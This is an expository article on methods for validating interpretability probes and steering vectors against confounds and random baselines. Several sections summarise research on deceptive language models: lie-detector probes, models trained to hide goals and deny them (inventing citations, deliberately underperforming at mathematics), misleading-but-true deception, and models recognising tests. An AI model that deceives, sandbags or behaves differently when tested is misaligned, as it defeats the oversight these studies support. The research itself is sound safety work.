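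In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offer an explanation in which the network does represent truth. They find that true and false statements differ along two directions. Along one, g, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". The other, s, follows the XOR of truth and negation, so the sides swap for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns the sum of g and s, which have opposite effects on negated statements, as with the XORs that Marks studied. If s is more prominent, the probe does worse than guessing on negated statements, which would account for accuracies below 50 percent.

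The remedy is to train on both kinds of statement and keep g. A classifier built this way reached 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent on more realistic scenarios in which the model itself lied, so it passed the test that the earlier probes had failed. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that g might still be a combination of several features that happen to be correlated in their data.

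### Lie detectors and obedience

Later tests found such features. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger also worked on, examined published probes for truth, lies and deception. The researchers had language models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther. They collected 8,916 answers from three models and 15 such roles.

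Most of the probes ranked the assistant's true answers above the flat-earther's false ones. But the true answers always followed the assistant prompt and the false ones always followed a role prompt, so a probe could produce this ranking by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role prompt.

They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a rival concept. In one, examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, truth conflicts with obedience. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct, above "[11]", which follows the formatting instruction.

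The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Against likelihood | Against character's belief | Against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
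| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 against obedience, except one whose direction usually points the wrong way. The first row uses the kind of plain and negated statements that fixed the earlier problem with "not". Those statements break the correlation between truth and negation, but they leave truth correlated with obedience.

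The new probe trains on similar statements and adds questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. In these added examples, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the prompt, so perfect scores when truth is tested against likelihood and obedience are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The role-play scores, which stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models, are better evidence because the training data contained no flat-earther role-play.

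The choice of training contrast matters for deception probes more generally. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6 percent of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the layer. One would expect this sensitivity if different prompts lead to directions for different concepts.

Even a direction that perfectly detected falsehood would miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

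### When the text cannot give the answer away

A text-only classifier cannot tell lies from honest statements if the same words are a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Telling FIBS*, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. One version, for example, invents citations when asked about AI safety. They asked each version about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it did not have, where a denial is honest.

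The probes were trained on a different kind of falsehood, in which the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. The most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight model versions. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two versions trained to have a hidden gender, and 0.63 on one trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics.

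For most of these models, the result rules out the hypothesis that the probe responds only to the wording of the denial. The probe might still be responding to a familiar topic, because a question about the model's own goal also touches on something from its recent training. This seems less likely than it would for a probe trained on hidden goals, since detecting familiar topics would not have helped this probe fit its training data.

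One version of the model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers but 0.75 for free users, for whom the researchers had trained the model to behave as it did originally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free users. They give a similar explanation for the weak result on mathematics, where the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the probe had failed to separate the denials, and nobody has an independent measure of what the model believes.

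The researchers could also extract this information without the probe. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A second test had a similar result with simpler probes. On politically sensitive questions, models developed in China sometimes give false answers and sometimes true ones. All four types of probe, including one that averages ordinary linear probes from several layers, scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge model rated as clearly false or clearly true, so scores may be lower on ambiguous answers.

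### Is it a test, or does it look like one?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests could behave better in them than elsewhere. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from chats with users. But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and chats do not. Almost all examples with the same format therefore have the same label, so shuffling labels within format groups changes almost nothing and can't show whether the probe detects evaluation awareness or just format.

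Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore varied context and format separately. She matched the benchmark questions and chat requests in length, and had a language model rewrite some of the requests as benchmark questions. As an informal counterpart to the benchmarks, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test. She trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B:

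| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe tracked the format in every row. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the format, had almost no effect, so formal language did not explain the result.

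The second probe could get its good results by recognizing what ShareGPT users tend to ask about, because all the user requests come from that one collection and none of the test prompts do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe as recovering a genuine signal of context, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support. Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as a test.

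*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in framing, such as whether they mention a benchmark, so length and topic are unlikely to explain the direction. The direction could still respond to words such as "benchmark" rather than to being tested, and these pairs can't distinguish the two because they differ in exactly those words.

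### Rivals that nobody has named

Each of these tests rules out only the confounds it was designed to test. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored nearly perfectly in tests against likelihood, a character's belief and obedience, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that the probe probably tracks another confound they have not identified.

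General-purpose checks do not distinguish the named concept from a correlated one. *Caught in the Act* uses a check that repeatedly removes the probe's direction from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. This estimates how many directions can sort the data, but those can include a direction for length.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could be mistaken for truth in such datasets, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Researchers can test some of these by collecting true statements that few people believe, but they cannot separate truth from what they themselves believe. A researcher has to accept a statement to label it as true, so no correctly labelled dataset can contain a true statement that its author rejects. A direction that tracks what the people who write datasets believe would therefore pass every test those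 people could write.

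## What does a comparison with random vectors test?

A researcher who can't think of any more specific alternatives to test can still compare the direction with a thousand random vectors. This takes a line of code and no new data. Because of how random vectors behave in a space with thousands of dimensions, the comparison covers very few of the possible alternatives, though it can seem to cover all of them, including those nobody has thought of.

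### A thousand nearly perpendicular vectors

An *isotropic random vector* is equally likely to point anywhere. To draw one, fill a vector with d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and scale it to length one. Call it r, and let u be the direction under study. Since r has no preferred direction, we may turn the axes so that u lies along the first one. The cosine between the two vectors is then the first coordinate of r:

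u·r = r₁

The squared coordinates of r add up to one and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average of r₁² is 1/d. The average of r₁ itself is zero, because r and −r are equally likely. Therefore

standard deviation of u·r = 1/√d

In 5,120 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2-13B's activations, this is about 0.014. The best of 1,000 draws reaches a cosine of about 0.05 (an angle of 87 degrees), and the best of a million reaches about 0.07.

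The random vectors are also nearly perpendicular to every rival of u. Suppose u is actually the direction for length that sorted 80 percent of the statements correctly in the earlier example. The 1,000 random vectors contain hardly any of the length direction, so u will very likely outperform them all, and the researcher can report p = 1/1001. This result rejects the hypothesis that an arbitrary direction would have done as well, but it does not reject the length hypothesis, because a direction for length is not arbitrary.

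### Activations do not fill the space evenly

Real activations are *anisotropic*, meaning that they vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. If Σ is their covariance matrix and tr Σ is the sum of its diagonal entries, the share of the total variance that lies along u is

share(u) = uᵀΣu / tr Σ

For isotropic draws this share averages exactly 1/d, whatever the activations look like. A direction fitted to the activations usually has a larger share, even if it means nothing. Take a difference of means computed from shuffled labels. It consists of sampling noise, and this noise is largest where the activations vary most. Its share of the variance is therefore typically about

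tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)²

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions. Ten carry 5 percent of the variance each, and the other 990 split the remaining half evenly. An isotropic vector then captures 0.1 percent of the variance on average and rarely more than 0.2 percent. The meaningless difference of means captures about 2.5 percent, so it will nearly always capture more than any of 500 isotropic draws.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind* uses 636 sentences scored for the state of mind they express, from collapse to unity, and fits a direction that predicts the scores in each of five representations. The fitted directions captured between 1.63 and 4.82 percent of the variance. In every representation, the fitted direction captured more variance than any of 500 random directions, which averaged between 0.049 and 0.259 percent. Those averages could have been calculated without drawing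 any random directions, because they are about one divided by the number of dimensions. That is 1/2,048, or 0.049 percent, for the largest representation and 1/384, or 0.260 percent, for the smallest.

The study also fitted directions to shuffled scores, using the same activations and fitting procedure. These directions captured less variance than the direction fitted to the real scores but more than the isotropic random directions. Part of the real direction's advantage over the random directions therefore comes from being fitted to these activations, regardless of the scores.

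An ablation test gives clearer evidence that the scores matter. In one representation, removing the real direction lowered the R² of a new probe from 0.791 to 0.499, while removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores left it at 0.789. In Qwen2.5-3B's activations, the R² fell from 0.781 to 0.273 after the real ablation and to 0.776 after the control. Removing just any fitted direction therefore does not cause such a large drop. An isotropic direction would have been too weak a control, because removing one deletes only about 1/d of the variance.

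However, a direction for contemplative phrasing would pass the same test, and the study acknowledges that the higher-scoring sentences may use more of it.

### Why random probes average 0.5

Some researchers use random directions as probes and report their average AUROC. Reversing a direction reverses the order of every pair of examples, so

AUROC(−u) = 1 − AUROC(u)

An isotropic draw is as likely to be −u as u. This symmetry makes the average over random directions 0.5 for any two datasets, however much they differ. Only the spread around that average depends on the data.

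The spread can be large. Suppose that the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix W, and that their means differ by the vector Δ. Then

AUROC(u) = Φ( u·Δ / √(2uᵀWu) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a random u, the numerator has a standard deviation of ‖Δ‖/√d, and the denominator is roughly √(2 tr W / d). The dimension cancels. A random direction picks up very little of the difference between the classes, but it also picks up very little of the variation within them. If the means are as far apart as a typical activation is from its own class mean, about a third of random directions have an AUROC above 0.76 or below 0.24, and the average is still 0.5.

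*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relies on such an average. The paper tested whether its probe could distinguish 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 ordinary user requests in the WildChat collection. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. Random probes from ten seeds stayed close to 0.5 at every layer, and the paper concludes that the separation is specific to the probe's direction rather than a generic property of the activations.

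The average of 0.5 doesn't support this conclusion. The narrow bands around it might, because they suggest that few random directions separate the prompts well, but it is unclear what the bands measure. One passage describes a single new direction for each seed, while another numbers the directions within each seed, which suggests there were several. If the plotted values are averages over several directions, the bands will be narrow even if the values for single directions vary widely. With 100 prompts of each kind, sampling alone would give the values for single directions a standard deviation of about 0.04.

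Even if the bands do show the scatter of single directions, the control cannot rule out differences between the two sets of prompts as the explanation. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role and press it to mislead someone. In one, a supermarket manager has to tell a customer that the shop is closing because the area is unsafe, when it has actually run out of money. A direction for role-play would separate these prompts from ordinary requests, and it would beat random directions just as easily as a direction for being tested would. The paper lists the differences in topic, style and length between the two sets among its limitations.

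Its better argument is that the probe comes from closely matched pairs of prompts. Matching keeps role-play from varying within the pairs, but the resulting direction may still overlap with one for role-play. The results for Nemotron3-49B are a reason to worry about this. Averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the later layers, and a threshold set on two other benchmarks pointed the wrong way on MASK. The paper calls this separation real but says its sign depends on the benchmark. A direction that represents being tested should have the same sign on all of them.

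If 0.3 counts as separation, it should also count for the random probes. The statistic should then be the absolute distance from 0.5, which is above zero on average for random probes.

The same paper makes better use of random directions when it checks whether prompts that the probe scores as tests also lead the model to mention being tested, as rated by another language model. It measures this with the absolute rank correlation at the best layer, and symmetry does not force the average of that measure to a fixed value. The baseline is the highest value from ten seeds of random directions. Only two of the six probes beat it, with 0.188 against 0.134 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 for Olmo3-7B. This baseline is demanding, since a meaningless probe would beat the best of ten only about once in eleven tries. The paper reasonably concludes that probe scores and mentions of being tested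 are only weakly related.

### Were autoencoder errors pathological?

A random vector can keep the shape of real activations if the researcher draws it from a normal distribution with their mean μ and covariance Σ:

r = μ + Az, where AAᵀ = Σ

Here z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. The result is a *covariance-matched random vector*. It varies where real activations vary, but it lacks finer structure such as clusters of related inputs. (Estimating Σ takes activations from a lot of text. With fewer activations than dimensions, some directions get a variance of zero.)

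Replacing isotropic vectors with covariance-matched ones removed most of a well-known anomaly. An SAE rebuilds each activation x only approximately, so its reconstruction SAE(x) lies at some distance ε from x. In 2024 Wes Gurnee measured how much this error matters to GPT-2 small. He replaced x with SAE(x) while the model ran and compared its next-token probabilities P before the change with the probabilities Q after it:

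KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

This is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. As a baseline, Gurnee replaced x with a random point at the same distance ε, with every direction equally likely. On two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors adding up across the text don't fully explain it.

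Gurnee called the errors "pathological". The result suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs, and that shrinking the errors might not make the reconstructions more faithful. He also noted that real activations are not isotropic, which might explain some of the difference.

SAE errors are not isotropic either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. The errors therefore share some of the activations' structure, while most of the length of an isotropic noise vector lies in directions along which activations hardly vary.

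Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already moved away from isotropic noise in an interim report, Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They pushed an activation toward either another real activation or a covariance-matched random one, and measured how far they could push it before the model's predictions changed. Isotropic directions had much less effect than covariance-matched ones. Pushes toward real activations changed the predictions at shorter distances than pushes toward covariance-matched random ones, which they took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to the directions of its own features.

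This baseline had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified. A push from x toward a target t gives

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

The push adds some of t but also removes some of x. At α = 0.5, it removes half of the original activation and half of the information about the text that the activation carried to the later layers. Adding an SAE feature does not remove anything in this way, so the comparison is unfair.

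Lee and Heimersheim replaced the target with the difference between two activations that have nothing to do with x. They called these directions *mixtures*. In the table, r stands for a covariance-matched random vector and a for a real activation from other text:

| Direction | Before scaling to length one | Removes some of x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | z | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | r − x | yes |
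| Covariance-matched mixture | r₁ − r₂ | no |
| Real difference | a − x | yes |
| Real mixture | a₁ − a₂ | no |

Subtracting two activations cancels their common mean. If activations are sums of feature directions, a real mixture is too, though some of its feature directions have a negative sign that may have no meaning in the model.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both kinds of difference changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures. The covariance-matched mixture still had a clearly larger effect than isotropic noise, but it had nearly the same effect as the real mixture, so most of the special sensitivity to real activations had disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the interim report saying he was now less confident in that result. It is unclear why subtracting x would have favoured the real targets, since the random targets involved the same subtraction.

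Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same size. Most of this gap disappeared when they compared the reconstructions with the mixtures instead. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features all had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched mixture. Agreement varied considerably between layers. The SAE's effect was sometimes larger than the mixture's and sometimes smaller, and they could not explain why.

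Gurnee's measurements were therefore correct, and they reject the hypothesis that an SAE error matters only because of its length. The mixtures test whether length and the shape of the activations are enough to explain the damage, and at layer 6 they seem to be. This result is only weakly favorable to the SAEs, because an SAE that preserved what matters most for the model's output should make errors that do less damage than a random change of the same length in an activation-like direction.

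The new baseline also weakened a claim in the SAEs' favour. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that pushing an activation along an SAE feature changes the output more than pushing it in an isotropic direction, which suggested that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim found the same for every SAE they tested. Compared with the covariance-matched mixture, however, some SAEs' features had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had the larger effects, possibly because they lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most.

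These results are averages over many tokens in one small model. Lee and Heimersheim also looked at individual tokens, where the advantage of mixtures over isotropic noise was less clear.

A random vector with the same covariance as real activations can still behave differently from them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations toward various targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets and their SAE reconstructions, but step 52 for random targets. To imitate real activations more closely, the researchers had to combine SAE features while controlling how many were active and how similar their directions were. Such vectors are a stricter baseline than covariance-matched ones, but using them assumes that the SAE's features describe activations well, so they cannot be used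 to test that assumption.

### Are individual neurons special?

Random directions are also used in a debate about *neurons*, which in a language model are the individual numbers inside the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Neurons may be more meaningful than other directions in the same space because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one individually. The rival hypothesis is that any set of perpendicular axes would look about as meaningful to someone who searched it for patterns.

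A *randomly rotated basis* tests this. If a is the vector of neuron activations and R is a random rotation, the researcher computes

a′ = Ra

and studies the coordinates of a′ as if they were neurons. The rotation keeps the number of units, the distances between activations and everything that a linear probe can read. It removes only the alignment with the neurons. If human raters or automatic descriptions make as much sense of the rotated coordinates, the neurons' scores are no evidence that neurons are special.

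The results for image networks conflict. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. *How to understand "individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space"?* quotes a *Distill* article reporting that Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found neurons to be interpretable more often than random directions.

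One difficulty is treating both sides of the comparison the same way. Many neurons are close to zero most of the time, while a rotated coordinate mixes thousands of neurons and is rarely close to zero. This difference alone may make the neuron easier to describe. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* discusses a similar problem with SAE features, which have a learned threshold that removes weak activations. To compare them fairly, researchers have to check whether neurons or random directions would do just as well with such a threshold.

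Comparing neurons with a better basis is a different test from comparing them with random vectors. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the main directions of variation in the image network AlexNet were easier to interpret than its most important neurons. Neurons could be harder to interpret than these directions and still be far easier to interpret than a random basis.

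In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire revived the case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. It contrasts this with a 2023 study that found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in a different model. Both the models and the tools for describing them have changed since then. Better tools might also find one main job for many random directions, so the contrast with 2023 does not establish that neurons are special.

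The essay also reports retraining an old image network, InceptionV1, with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. This comparison is better controlled, and it supports the claim that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret, though a rotated basis might have become easier to interpret too.

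*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute. Its main results use other comparisons. For example, a judge model given a description of a neuron could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This tests whether the description is informative, but directions that depend little on training can also get good descriptions, as Heap and colleagues found with SAEs on randomized networks.

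Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested neurons mainly by intervening on them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. These comparisons are useful for choosing a tool, but they do not replace the neurons with rotated coordinates, so they do not show how often an arbitrary direction would contribute two unrelated concepts.

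A rotated basis would be especially useful for testing sparsity, the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8 percent) for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and measured the share of neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, although the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

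A random rotation gives almost any vector coordinates that roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8 percent of these hold about 38 percent of the vector's squared length. Keeping only 320 rotated coordinates would therefore discard about 62 percent of the squared length. We can compare the resulting rise in loss with the 2.9 percent, and a much larger rise would be good evidence that the model's computation is sparse in its neurons and not in an arbitrary basis.

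## Is a steering effect specific to the direction?

Adding a truth direction to a network's activations may raise the probability of the answer TRUE, but other vectors may raise it too. Any large enough vector disturbs the computation and can change the model's answers for reasons unrelated to truth. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with other vectors of comparable strength. The outcome depends on how they compare strength and on how closely the other vectors resemble the original.

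### Reversing the vector

The cheapest control is to subtract the vector instead of adding it. Let E(v) be the average change in a behaviour score after adding v. We can split it into two parts:

signed part: S(v) = [E(v) − E(−v)] / 2

disturbance part: D(v) = [E(v) + E(−v)] / 2

The effect of adding a vector v, E(v), is the sum of a signed part, which changes sign when v is negated, and a disturbance part, which stays the same. For example, if adding the truth direction raises the log odds of TRUE by 3 and subtracting it lowers them by 2, the signed part is 2.5 and the disturbance part is 0.5.

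Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered two models as they wrote stories. The direction came from a probe that predicts whether the next event will be social, which means it will change the relations between characters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, at the second-highest strength, adding the vector raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. The signed part is therefore 20.7 points and the disturbance part −3.6. In Gemma-4-31B, adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated. Stories without any events counted as zero, so degenerated text could lower the share by itself. A researcher who had only subtracted the vector from Gemma would have seen the intended drop and might have attributed it to the direction. Gemma also had the most accurate probes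 of the four models in the study, so an accurate probe did not guarantee that steering would work.

A large signed part does not show which concept the vector represents. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and steered along the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers. When models replied "Yes" or "No", each unit of steering raised the log odds of the verdict "correct" by 2.39. A vector that only promoted the word "Yes" would do the same. When the replies were letters instead, the effect was 1.30 if A meant correct and 0.46 if B did. The average, 0.88, is the effect on the verdict, and half the difference, 0.42, is the effect of promoting the letter A. The vector does shift the verdict, but part of its effect in a single format may come from the wording.

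### Null effects that average to zero

The effects of random vectors also have signed parts. Averaging over many isotropic draws cancels these and leaves only the average disturbance part, for the same reason that random probes have an average AUROC of 0.5. Suppose half the random vectors raise a score by 4 and half lower it by 4. Their average effect is zero, but an observed effect of 3 would be unremarkable, so researchers have to compare it with the spread of the null effects.

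Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the averages and some information about the spread. The study tests *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which steers with the average difference between activations on pairs of texts with opposite answers, on seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj selected 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength, and compared the CAA vector in each with 20 vectors from each of three null models. The first uses random vectors of the same length as the CAA vector. The second scales random vectors until they change the language model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector does, measured by KL divergence. The third, sign randomization, swaps the positive and negative members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging.

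CAA moved the probability of the target behaviour by 0.124 in the intended direction on average, while the null vectors' averages lay between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model. Symmetry alone would bring the null averages close to zero, though Raj cites the contrast as evidence of specificity. Even the disturbance part of the effect tends to cancel here, because the study steers most behaviours both up and down and counts a change in the intended direction as a gain.

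A more informative figure is the percentage of combinations in which CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its null effects:

| Model | Same length | Same KL divergence | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All 109 combinations | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

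With 20 draws, exceeding this percentile is nearly the same as beating all of them, which a meaningless vector would do in 5 to 10 percent of cases. CAA does so far more often against every null model. But in 30 of the 109 combinations, at least one sign-randomized vector did about as well as the CAA vector, even though the sign-randomized vectors also averaged close to zero.

### How hard should a random vector push?

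CAA's success rate fell from 96 to 84 percent when Raj matched random vectors by KL divergence instead of length. To see why the two can differ, take a small push of strength c along a vector v. The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the push is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Suppose the predictions are four times as sensitive to the CAA vector as to a random vector. At equal length, the CAA vector then causes 16 times the KL divergence. The random vector barely disturbs the model, so outperforming it is easy. For equal KL divergence, the random vector has to be four times as long.

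Matching by length therefore tests whether a direction changes the behaviour more per unit of length, while matching by KL divergence tests whether it changes the behaviour more for the same amount of change on unrelated prompts. The second test is closer to what people mean by a specific effect, but its result depends on which prompts the researcher counts as unrelated and how many tokens they compare. The researcher may also be unable to find a match. In Mistral, where CAA's success rate fell furthest, only 82 percent of Raj's attempted matches succeeded.

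### SteerCheck

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined a single steering vector much more closely. They used CAA to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and measured how far the vector shifted the log odds of the desired answer on 128 questions. They drew 320 vectors from each null model and adjusted the strength of every vector until the KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The PCA vectors are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.

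The CAA vector had an effect of 4.232. The table compares this with the null effects and also describes how similar the null vectors are to the CAA vector:

| Null model | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.232 | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.841 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
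| Random signs | 4.115 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

At the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, the CAA vector passed against the isotropic and PCA vectors but failed against sign randomization. Four sign-randomized vectors exceeded it, and it would have passed if only two had. Those four were close to it in direction, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

The plan also included a criterion for the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so the vector clearly had the opposite of the intended effect on at least seven questions. The vector failed this criterion against all three null models. Luo and colleagues do not know how often a good vector would pass, and they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for specificity rather than evidence against it.

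The isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.120, or 26.5 percent of the CAA vector's. Their signed parts cancel, so this average is almost entirely disturbance. Pushing the model in an arbitrary direction therefore makes it look less sycophantic on this score. Disturbance is a much smaller share of the CAA vector's effect. Reversing that vector changed the score by −3.898, so its signed part is 4.07 and its disturbance part is only 0.17, or 4 percent of the effect.

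Luo and colleagues also sorted all 960 null vectors by their cosine with the CAA vector. Those with a cosine near 0.30 had 73 percent of its effect on average, and those near 0.90 had 97 percent. They conclude that the isotropic comparison cannot support a claim of uniqueness, since vectors that differ considerably from the CAA vector also have large effects. The conclusion is right, but the 73 percent overstates how well those vectors do the same job. Pairing the published averages at roughly opposite cosines separates the signed part from the disturbance:

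| Size of cosine | Effect, positive cosine | Effect, negative cosine | Signed part | Disturbance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.305 | 1.089 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 3.596 | −0.704 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | 4.125 | −3.404 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 4.232 | −3.898 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The signed part grows almost in proportion to the cosine. At cosines of 0.12, 0.49 and 0.89, it reaches 15, 53 and 93 percent of its full value. This is what one would expect if these vectors worked to the extent that they contain the CAA direction. Much of the effect at 0.30 is then probably disturbance. (The split is approximate, because the averages pool three null models and the cosines are not exact opposites.)

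Another of their experiments gives better evidence against uniqueness. They measured the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and built vectors that had a chosen cosine with it and were otherwise random. At a cosine of 0.20 and the same KL divergence, these vectors had an average effect of 4.271, slightly more than the CAA vector's, although each should be nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector.

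### Why random signs preserve the direction

In a space with thousands of dimensions, it may seem odd that randomized vectors resemble the original so closely. Luo and colleagues explain it with a short derivation. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let u be the average difference scaled to length one. Sign randomization produces

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The component of v along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, with pᵢ = dᵢ·u. Because the signs are independent, the products of different terms average to zero. This gives

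standard deviation of v·u = rms(p) / √n

typical length of v = rms(‖d‖) / √n

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The cosine is v·u divided by the length of v, so √n cancels and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖)

For the anti-sycophancy vector, A is 0.606 and the measured standard deviation is 0.577. For isotropic vectors, the standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.014. Collecting more pairs does not help, because A depends on how much the pairs have in common, not on how many there are.

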